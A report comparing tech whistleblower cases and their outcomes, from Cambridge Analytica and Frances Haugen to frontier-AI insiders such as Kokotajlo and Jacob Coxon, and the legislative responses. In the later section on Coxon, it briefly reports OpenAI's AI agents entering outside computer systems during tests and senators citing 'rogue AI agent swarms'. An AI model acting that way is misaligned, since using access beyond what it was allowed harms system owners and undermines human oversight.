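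David Colapinto, a whistleblower lawyer, was more hopeful in *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?* (Arbel, 2021). He noted that the US Labor Department had long protected environmental and nuclear-safety whistleblowers who spoke to reporters, and that Sarbanes-Oxley copied the language of those laws. A partner at his firm had argued for the auditors in the Boeing case and lost. Courts had not decided whether Dodd-Frank protected whistleblowers who spoke to reporters. There was also some doubt about whether either law covered Haugen after she left the company, though Tye expected judges to rule that they did.

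Facebook did not sue Haugen, so no court decided whether she had a legal right to share the documents with a newspaper. One Facebook executive repeatedly called the documents "stolen", and another promised not to retaliate against her for speaking to Congress, without mentioning the press. Eric Havian, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told NPR that her "greatest protections are actually non-legal", because Facebook would look terrible if it attacked her. The SEC complaints strengthened her public position and probably helped deter a lawsuit, since suing over the *Journal*'s copies would have looked like revenge on a government witness.

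For classified material, even that indirect benefit is doubtful. Tye was a whistleblower himself in 2014, when he objected to how the NSA collected Americans' communications without a warrant under a presidential order. He took his concerns to two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, and submitted an article to government reviewers before the *Washington Post* published it. He paid about $13,000 in legal fees. He avoided prosecution, but he could describe the problem only in outline and could not publish any classified documents to prove it.

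## Why did some technology disclosures change more than others?

In 2022, less than a year after Haugen testified, Whistleblower Aid helped Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, take a similar route. He had internal documents, free lawyers, complaints on file with federal agencies, coverage from two national newsrooms and a Senate hearing. Yet as far as the public record shows, no US agency has penalised Twitter over what he disclosed, so good preparation can't fully explain Haugen's results.

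In seven well-known cases, disclosures led to penalties or new limits mainly when they gave officials a claim they could prove under an existing law. Companies also backed down over products they had not yet launched, which were easy to abandon.

### Christopher Wylie and Cambridge Analytica, 2018

Wylie, a Canadian data specialist, worked until 2014 for SCL, the British company behind the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. SCL had hired Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, to gather data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people took it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, so the quiz reached up to 87 million profiles. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to SCL. Katyal notes that Wylie claimed that harvesting the profiles was his idea. Beri and Baker count 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers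 in their sample as complicit in what they exposed.

Wylie gave emails, invoices and a contract to Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist at the *Observer*, which published the story on 17 March 2018 alongside the *New York Times*. He also took his evidence to Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The *Guardian* had already reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using data from Facebook profiles, and Facebook had asked the firm to delete the data and accepted its assurance that it had. By 2018, a named witness had documents to support the story, and Donald Trump, whose campaign had hired the firm, was president.

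Facebook lost about $100 billion in market value within two weeks. Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April, and Cambridge Analytica closed in May. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could punish Facebook for breaching a 2012 order that forbade it to mislead users about their privacy. In July 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty. Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law in force at the time. The scandal also helped a privacy measure that campaigners were already trying to put on the California ballot. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018, and legislators passed a privacy law that June to keep the measure from going to a vote.

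The largest award, New Mexico's $25 billion judgment, came eight years later. The jury had found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer-protection laws, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026), so the award comes to about $580 per violation. Forty-eight other states had already settled similar claims. Meta argued that the state had proved no harm and proposed between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Meta plans to appeal.

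None of these penalties required proof that Cambridge Analytica had changed anyone's vote. The British regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some of the firm's staff doubted its predictions. Wylie lost his Facebook and Instagram accounts and risked a lawsuit for breaking his NDA, but the companies most likely to sue him were insolvent within two months.

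### Jack Poulson and Google's Dragonfly, 2018

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018, using documents from a source other than Poulson, a research scientist at Google. Dragonfly was a prototype search engine for China that would hide results the government censored. Google had stopped offering a censored service there eight years earlier. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such projects. Poulson raised his objections with managers, resigned at the end of August and explained his reasons to The Intercept in September.

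He then wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question a Google executive about privacy. He said the prototype would let a Chinese partner company look up a user's searches by phone number, and that the list of banned terms included "human rights". The letter was mostly testimony, but senators could read it alongside the leaked documents.

Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated Dragonfly. No US law had clearly forbidden the project, and no new law followed. Poulson deserves only part of the credit. The Intercept reported that work had largely stopped by December 2018, after Google's privacy staff discovered that the team was using search queries from a Google-owned Chinese website without having asked them to review the practice. Vice President Mike Pence had also publicly told Google to end the project. Poulson gave up a well-paid job and later founded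 Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies' government contracts.

### Sophie Zhang and political manipulation on Facebook, 2020–2021

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist working on fake likes and comments, and found that politicians were benefiting from them. In Honduras, an administrator of President Juan Orlando Hernández's page also controlled hundreds of pages that posed as people. During six weeks in 2018, nearly four in five of the users who liked the president's posts were fake. Facebook took almost a year to act on her report. It took more than a year to act in Azerbaijan, where the ruling party's supporters used thousands of fake pages to harass the opposition.

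Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020, citing her performance. She refused $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. On her last day she posted a long memo for her colleagues, and BuzzFeed News obtained it and published extracts. In April 2021 Zhang went to the *Guardian* under her own name, and the newspaper ran a series based on her account and internal documents. Facebook replied that it had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts and was working on the problem worldwide.

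Publicity may have helped with the Azerbaijani network, which Facebook removed less than a month after the BuzzFeed story, but Zhang's disclosures otherwise changed little. The officials who would normally investigate political manipulation in Honduras and Azerbaijan worked for the governments that benefited from it. An Indian parliamentary committee wanted to hear from her about a network linked to a ruling-party politician, but the speaker did not give the required permission. In October 2021, she testified to the British committee examining the draft online-safety bill, a week before Haugen did, and drew far less attention.

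### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security, 2022

Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, had run research programs for the US Defense Department. Twitter hired him in November 2020, after a teenager and his accomplices took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. It dismissed him in January 2022, and that July he filed complaints with the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. The *Washington Post* and CNN reported on the complaints on 23 August, and he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee three weeks later.

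Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to its live systems and sensitive user data, that many of its servers ran outdated software, and that the company had never complied with a 2011 FTC order to protect users' information. Twitter called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

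Twitter was already suing Elon Musk, who was trying to escape his agreement to buy the company for $44 billion. A judge in Delaware let Musk add Zatko's allegations to his counterclaims, but Musk changed his mind before the trial and completed the purchase on 27 October. He immediately dismissed the executives whom Zatko had accused. No court ever tested the allegations, and the takeover gave the press a more dramatic story to cover. The FTC kept investigating Twitter's compliance with the agency's order, but much of its attention shifted to Musk's decisions.

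Zatko suffered less than most whistleblowers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over lost pay, under terms that still allowed him to report to the government. He later worked for the federal cybersecurity agency and returned to the Defense Department's research agency in 2024 as its chief information officer.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta, 2025

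Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2017. When the company dismissed her, she signed a severance agreement that included a non-disparagement clause and sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta says she accepted these terms along with a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Her lawyers say she had no reasonable alternative, and that Facebook dismissed her as she was preparing to document sexual harassment by her supervisor, Joel Kaplan. Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

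She filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Justice Department in March 2025. Her memoir, *Careless People*, appeared on 11 March 2025. In it, she accused executives of developing censorship tools to win the Chinese government's approval and of letting advertisers target teenagers when they felt vulnerable.

Four days before publication, Meta had asked for an emergency arbitration order. The hearing took place without Wynn-Williams. Her lawyers' *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Selendy Gay, 2026) alleges that Meta sent notice only to an old email address. On 12 March the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, to make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, and to retract earlier ones. He found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", according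 to Insurance Journal (2025).

Meta based its application on the severance agreement, not on defamation law, so the arbitrator did not have to decide whether *Careless People* was true. A Meta spokesman still said the ruling confirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (Fortune, 2025). The order did not bind the publisher, Macmillan, which stood by the book, and it became a number-one bestseller.

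On 31 March the arbitrator refused to lift the order and suggested that it barred Wynn-Williams from even talking informally with legislators. Nine days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee anyway. Senators opened several inquiries and sent Meta at least six letters. Meta called her testimony false and said it does not operate its services in China. No US agency has announced a penalty over her allegations.

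Meta's claims against Wynn-Williams have kept growing. In the arbitration, it is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the non-disparagement clause. In March 2026 it asked for a further $1,500 for each alleged violation of the emergency order, plus her income from the events in question. At the Hay Festival in Wales that May, Wynn-Williams sat on stage without speaking, next to Cadwalladr and the law professor Tim Wu. Meta asked for more penalties, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales of her book.

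In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to declare the order invalid (Ortutay, 2026), and a judge heard arguments in August. The order was still in force on 4 December, according to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026). The article quotes an essay in which she describes rehearsing sentences before saying them and fearing bankruptcy.

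The exit terms these insiders accepted or refused made a large difference to what happened to them afterwards. Zhang gave up $64,000 and could criticise Facebook freely. Wynn-Williams took a much larger payment and is still fighting over its terms nine years later.

### The cases side by side

The coverage column gives a rough estimate of how long each disclosure stayed regularly in the national news.

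| Person | Evidence | Breach of existing law? | Recipient with power to act | Bill or case already pending | Coverage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Documents | Yes, for phone records | None directly; courts and Congress acted on the press reports | Section 215 due to expire in 2015 | Years | End of bulk phone-records collection |
| Wylie | Documents and testimony | Yes: FTC order, British data law | British data regulator | British inquiry into political data; California ballot measure | Most of 2018, then at each penalty | $5 billion FTC penalty |
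| Poulson | Testimony, plus others' leaked documents | None clear | Senate committee | Senate privacy hearing | About five months | Google dropped Dragonfly |
| Zhang | Memo, documents and testimony | Mostly Facebook's own rules | British parliamentary committee | British online-safety bill | A few days in 2020, a few weeks in 2021 | Facebook removed some networks |
| Haugen | Documents and testimony | Alleged deception; Meta settled | SEC, Congress, state attorneys general | European and British bills; campaign against Instagram Kids | About three months, then at the 2026 trials | Instagram Kids shelved; states' settlement |
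| Zatko | Documents and testimony | Alleged breach of FTC order | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, Senate | Twitter's lawsuit against Musk | About two months | No known penalty |
| Wynn-Williams | Documents and testimony | Alleged; Meta denies it | SEC, Justice Department, Senate | None directly | On and off since March 2025 | Senate inquiries; no known penalty |

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Seven cases can't show how disclosures usually turn out. Researchers have better data on corporate fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. A few more exclusions left 216 alleged frauds.

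For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first exposed it. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who became famous for warning her chief executive.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, but the media's share rises to 24% when frauds with larger fines and settlements count for more. Reporters have a career reason to prefer big targets. Of 17 who broke a fraud story, three (18%) had moved to a better job a year later, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. This may be one reason a story about Facebook and American elections attracted more reporters than one about Facebook and Honduras.

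The study also offers evidence that money encourages employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, so the rewards did not seem to encourage false accusations.

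However, the sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the researchers could not measure. The often-quoted average reward of $46.7 million comes from three settled cases, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Legal protection had no visible effect on how often employees were the ones to expose fraud. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave them new safeguards, their share of the frauds exposed fell from 18% to 13%, though with so few cases and only about two years of data after the law, the drop could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that a law protecting someone's current job does little about ostracism or a ruined career. This is plausible given that 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

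These results apply less well to technology. Researchers can use lawsuits to list alleged frauds and settlements to measure them, although nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody has a similar list of dangerous product decisions. An internal finding that an app harms some teenagers would enter a sample drawn from lawsuits only if investors sued over it.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

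Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing (23%), followed by safety violations (20%). They took the cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions about the person, the organisation and the disclosure.

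Beri and Baker argue that the moral motives found in at least 87% of cases do not show that rewards are unnecessary, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They therefore base their case for rewards mainly on laboratory experiments and the SEC's program rather than on their own sample. They also acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens moral motives.

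At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. Speaking out damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of them but helped those of 17% to 30%. At least four people received death threats.

Only four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample (13%) sought anonymity. Beri and Baker suspect that this figure is misleading, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues supports them. It gives two figures for employees who concealed their identity, 37% and 45%, both about three times as high.

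Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies:

- **Money:** pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and set penalties high enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law.
- **Protection:** ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats.
- **Anonymity:** accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a website, and secure the office's own computers.
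- **Staffing:** hire enough people to read the reports. The SEC, which receives tens of thousands of tips a year, gave awards to only 47 people in its 2024 financial year.
- **Trust and advice:** publicise the office, win endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule.

These proposals are sensible, but the 30 cases can't show that they would work. Everyone in the sample came forward, so the data can't show what would have persuaded the colleagues who kept quiet, as the paper acknowledges. The sample was also limited to disclosures that had succeeded, so they can't be compared with failed ones.

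The seven technology cases have a milder version of the same problem. Zhang's disclosures achieved little, but she still became well known. An insider who wrote to a regulator and never heard back would not appear in the table, even with better documents than Haugen's. With at least five possible explanations and only seven cases, the comparison can rule out some simple theories but can't measure how much each factor matters.

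### Which explanations hold up?

The best-supported explanation is that disclosures changed more when they gave someone a usable legal claim. Part of the support comes from comparing results within a single disclosure, where the source and the reporters stay the same. Snowden revealed that the government was collecting phone records in bulk without legal authority, and he also revealed surveillance that Section 702 authorised. Congress ended the bulk collection but renewed Section 702 twice. The research on teenagers that Haugen disclosed gave state officials a deception claim, which led to the $17.1 billion settlement that a judge approved in August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Her documents on moderation in Ethiopia gave American officials no obvious claim. A Kenyan court took more than two years to decide that it could hear a lawsuit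 that Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group filed against Meta in 2022.

In these comparisons, the disclosures that led to the most change mainly concerned Americans, so the nationality of the people affected may have mattered as much as the law. The two are hard to separate because American officials have both more legal power and more political reason to protect Americans than foreigners.

An alleged breach also tends to have less effect if it is hard to verify or reported late. Wylie's central claim was easy to check, because Facebook could count the profiles and soon published the number. The FTC would have needed a long technical investigation to establish whether Twitter's security was as bad as Zatko said, and by then the company had a new owner and different managers. Most of what Wynn-Williams saw happened by 2017, so the usual five-year limit on SEC penalties had passed for much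 of it before she complained in 2024.

Documents help most when the company would otherwise deny the basic facts. Earlier reports about phone records and Cambridge Analytica had limited effect until someone produced proof. But proof doesn't guarantee a response, since Zhang and Zatko also had documents. Witnesses are still useful after a court has the files. When Meta tried to keep a whistleblower from testifying in the states' case, the judge called it a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

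Access to a powerful recipient only partly explains why some disclosures changed more than others. Zatko complained to three federal agencies and testified in the Senate, with little visible result, while Snowden's disclosures led to more change even though he gave his documents only to journalists. Zhang's case suggests that outcomes do depend on whether any authority has both the power and the will to act.

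A pending bill or lawsuit gives officials an immediate use for new evidence, as it did with California's privacy law in 2018. It also makes a whistleblower's influence easy to overstate, because the change may have been coming anyway. Another risk is that someone will use the disclosure only while it serves their own purpose, as Musk did with Zatko's allegations before going through with his purchase of Twitter.

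Long news coverage is a poor explanation by itself for why some disclosures changed more than others. It is partly a result of change, since every hearing and penalty produces more stories. Wynn-Williams has been in the news on and off for more than 20 months, but many of the stories have been about Meta's efforts to silence her rather than the conduct she described.

Google dropped Dragonfly and Facebook shelved Instagram Kids before either product had users who would miss it or revenue that investors would notice losing. Google also already faced organised opposition from its employees, and Facebook from children's advocates and state officials. Legal claims do not explain either decision. Changing the formula that ranked Facebook's News Feed, or rebuilding Twitter's security, would have cost far more than shelving an unreleased product, and public embarrassment alone did not make either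 company do it.

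## What has happened when frontier-AI insiders spoke out?

Few frontier-AI insiders have released internal documents, and most have warned about conduct that no law clearly prohibited. Earlier technology cases suggest that such disclosures attract attention but rarely force change, and the record since 2024 mostly fits that pattern. OpenAI abandoned its restrictive exit agreements within days after a reporter published the paperwork. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached far more people and drew in dozens of members of Congress, but the public record shows no resulting federal law by early December.

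### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier.

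Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was failing to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that, by Aschenbrenner's account, the human-resources department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive details.

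OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that OpenAI had not told the public. This made his warning look more reasonable, but it doesn't show why he lost his job. He had raised his concerns internally with people who had the power to act, as companies recommend, but doing so did not protect him from dismissal.

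### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned from OpenAI the same month. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which would have banned him from criticising OpenAI for life. He expected his refusal to cost him vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and said on an online forum that he had given it up.

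Kelsey Piper's first story about the agreements appeared in Vox on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel people's shares. On 22 May Vox published a second story, based on company documents. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested shares. Emails showed that the company had given some departing employees seven days to sign and had warned them that refusing could affect their equity. On 23 May OpenAI released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

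No other AI insider case has produced such a quick and specific result. The first story put OpenAI on the defensive, and the documents made it hard for executives to blame an oversight. OpenAI also had little to lose by backing down, since it said it had never cancelled anyone's shares, and it needed to keep recruiting researchers who now knew about the terms. But *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), by two lawyers at the research group LawAI, points out that OpenAI's promise left the law unchanged, so another company could still propose similar contracts.

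### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
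- Let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important. The fourth principle was the most ambitious because it would have let employees decide when internal reporting had failed. No leading AI company has publicly accepted it.

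That July the *Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They said the company had made staff give up their right to government rewards for whistleblowers and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so this complaint, unlike the letter, alleged a breach of existing law. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC has not announced a penalty.

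The two disclosures had more influence on legislation. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the SEC complaint, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to Bullock and Arnold, the exit agreements helped persuade legislators that AI workers needed a separate law.

Many safety researchers at OpenAI gave up and left. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what researchers could publish, which had a "chilling effect". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its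 readiness for AGI, left in October and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

### Suchir Balaji's copyright claims

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the data used to train its models. He left in August 2024 and in October told the *New York Times* that the company was breaking copyright law. In an essay on his website, he went through the four factors that American courts use to decide whether copying is "fair use". He put most weight on whether the copy competes with the original, and cited research showing that visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had fallen after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replied that fair use and long-standing precedent allowed it to train on publicly available material.

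Balaji's case differs from most AI disclosures because courts were already considering his claim. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in November 2024 its lawyers named him in a filing as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died on 26 November, aged 26, before he could testify. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. His public argument rested mainly on legal reasoning that any outsider could have made, and his inside knowledge of how OpenAI collected and used its data would probably have been more useful to the court.

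### Departures in 2025 and early 2026

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal court to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed a plan to end the control that OpenAI's founding nonprofit had over its business, and described how leaders had pointed to that control to reassure and recruit staff. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It credited civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been examining the plan, so the former employees probably had a small part in the decision.

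Three departures became public within a few days in February 2026, including those of Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig at OpenAI. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not describe a specific decision or failure. Hitzig, a researcher, resigned with an essay in the *New York Times* about OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, so her essay was mostly an argument about a public decision.

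The third departure was Ryan Beiermeister's. She was a vice-president at OpenAI whose team wrote the rules for how people could use its products, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed her in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep children out of it. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. As with Aschenbrenner, the public learned of the employee's objection and the employer's different reason for the dismissal, but saw no records that would settle the dispute.

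### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months of them at Anthropic. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he was giving up his equity when he announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He was also leaving the industry.

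Coxon's most alarming statement was that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His argument was more careful. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move quickly, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

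Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could happen within a few years.

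These replies helped confirm Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, since Hubinger and Marks were describing their own views. They were much weaker evidence that the beliefs were right. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, with no calculation behind it that others could check. But he was in charge of the work, so Anthropic could hardly dismiss him as uninformed when he admitted that the company had no plan.

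Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. The next day, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, after several of its AI agents had entered outside computer systems during tests. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It argues that developers should advance at a controlled speed and that authoritarian states such as China must agree to do the same, according to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026). The agent incidents had already given both companies reasons to say these things, and it isn't clear how much Coxon influenced them.

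### The response in Congress

The reaction in Congress was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI employees, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, though some of his colleagues privately worried that it would take work from existing committees.

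Many of the proposals were older than Coxon's posts. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already written a bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Senator Ted Cruz said he was preparing legislation on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

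A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. They could cite events that had already happened, which were easier to defend than a prediction. Coxon had made the subject more urgent for their colleagues but had not given the senators a new fact to cite.

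Congressional leaders were less interested. The House had only a few working days left before a six-week election recess. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

Some sceptics had better arguments than Trump's. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Fortune reported another suspicion, that AI companies talk about threats to humanity because it makes their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and he gave up his shares, which makes a personal financial motive unlikely. The posts could still have benefited the companies, which were both preparing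 to sell shares to the public.

The federal government's main response that month was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September and Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but also after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, so he can take only part of the credit.

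### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council questioned AI companies sooner than Congress did. Its speaker, Julie Menin, called a hearing of the whole council for 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had agreed earlier. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI business, which had not answered its invitations, but Menin's spokesperson did not expect the business to send anyone.

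The New York City Council described this as the companies' first public testimony under oath since the recent incidents. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy staff. The witnesses listed in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) included Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence.

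The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers (BetaNYC, *NYC Council hearing transcripts*). Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which safeguard they would resist most strongly (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards*, 2026). This was a good question for a public hearing because the answer could help legislators even if the witness revealed no secrets. Not everyone thought extinction should be the focus, and a lawyer for the privacy group EPIC urged the council to deal with harms that AI was already causing New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026).

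A bill before the New York City Council would create a pilot program that gives whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovers from AI companies because of their reports. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the pilot the first of its kind in the country. Other bills would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and require outside checks on some systems before anyone could use them in the city.

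The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the package. In the Chamber's written testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that rewards for whistleblowers, private lawsuits, regulators' powers and possible criminal penalties would together create too much legal risk. He also questioned whether the city needed its own rules now that New York State had passed the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI. The bills were still proposals when the Chamber published his testimony on 26 October. Even if passed, the reward scheme would pay only when the city collects a penalty, so it may offer little to an insider whose concern involves no violation.

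### The three dismissals at OpenAI

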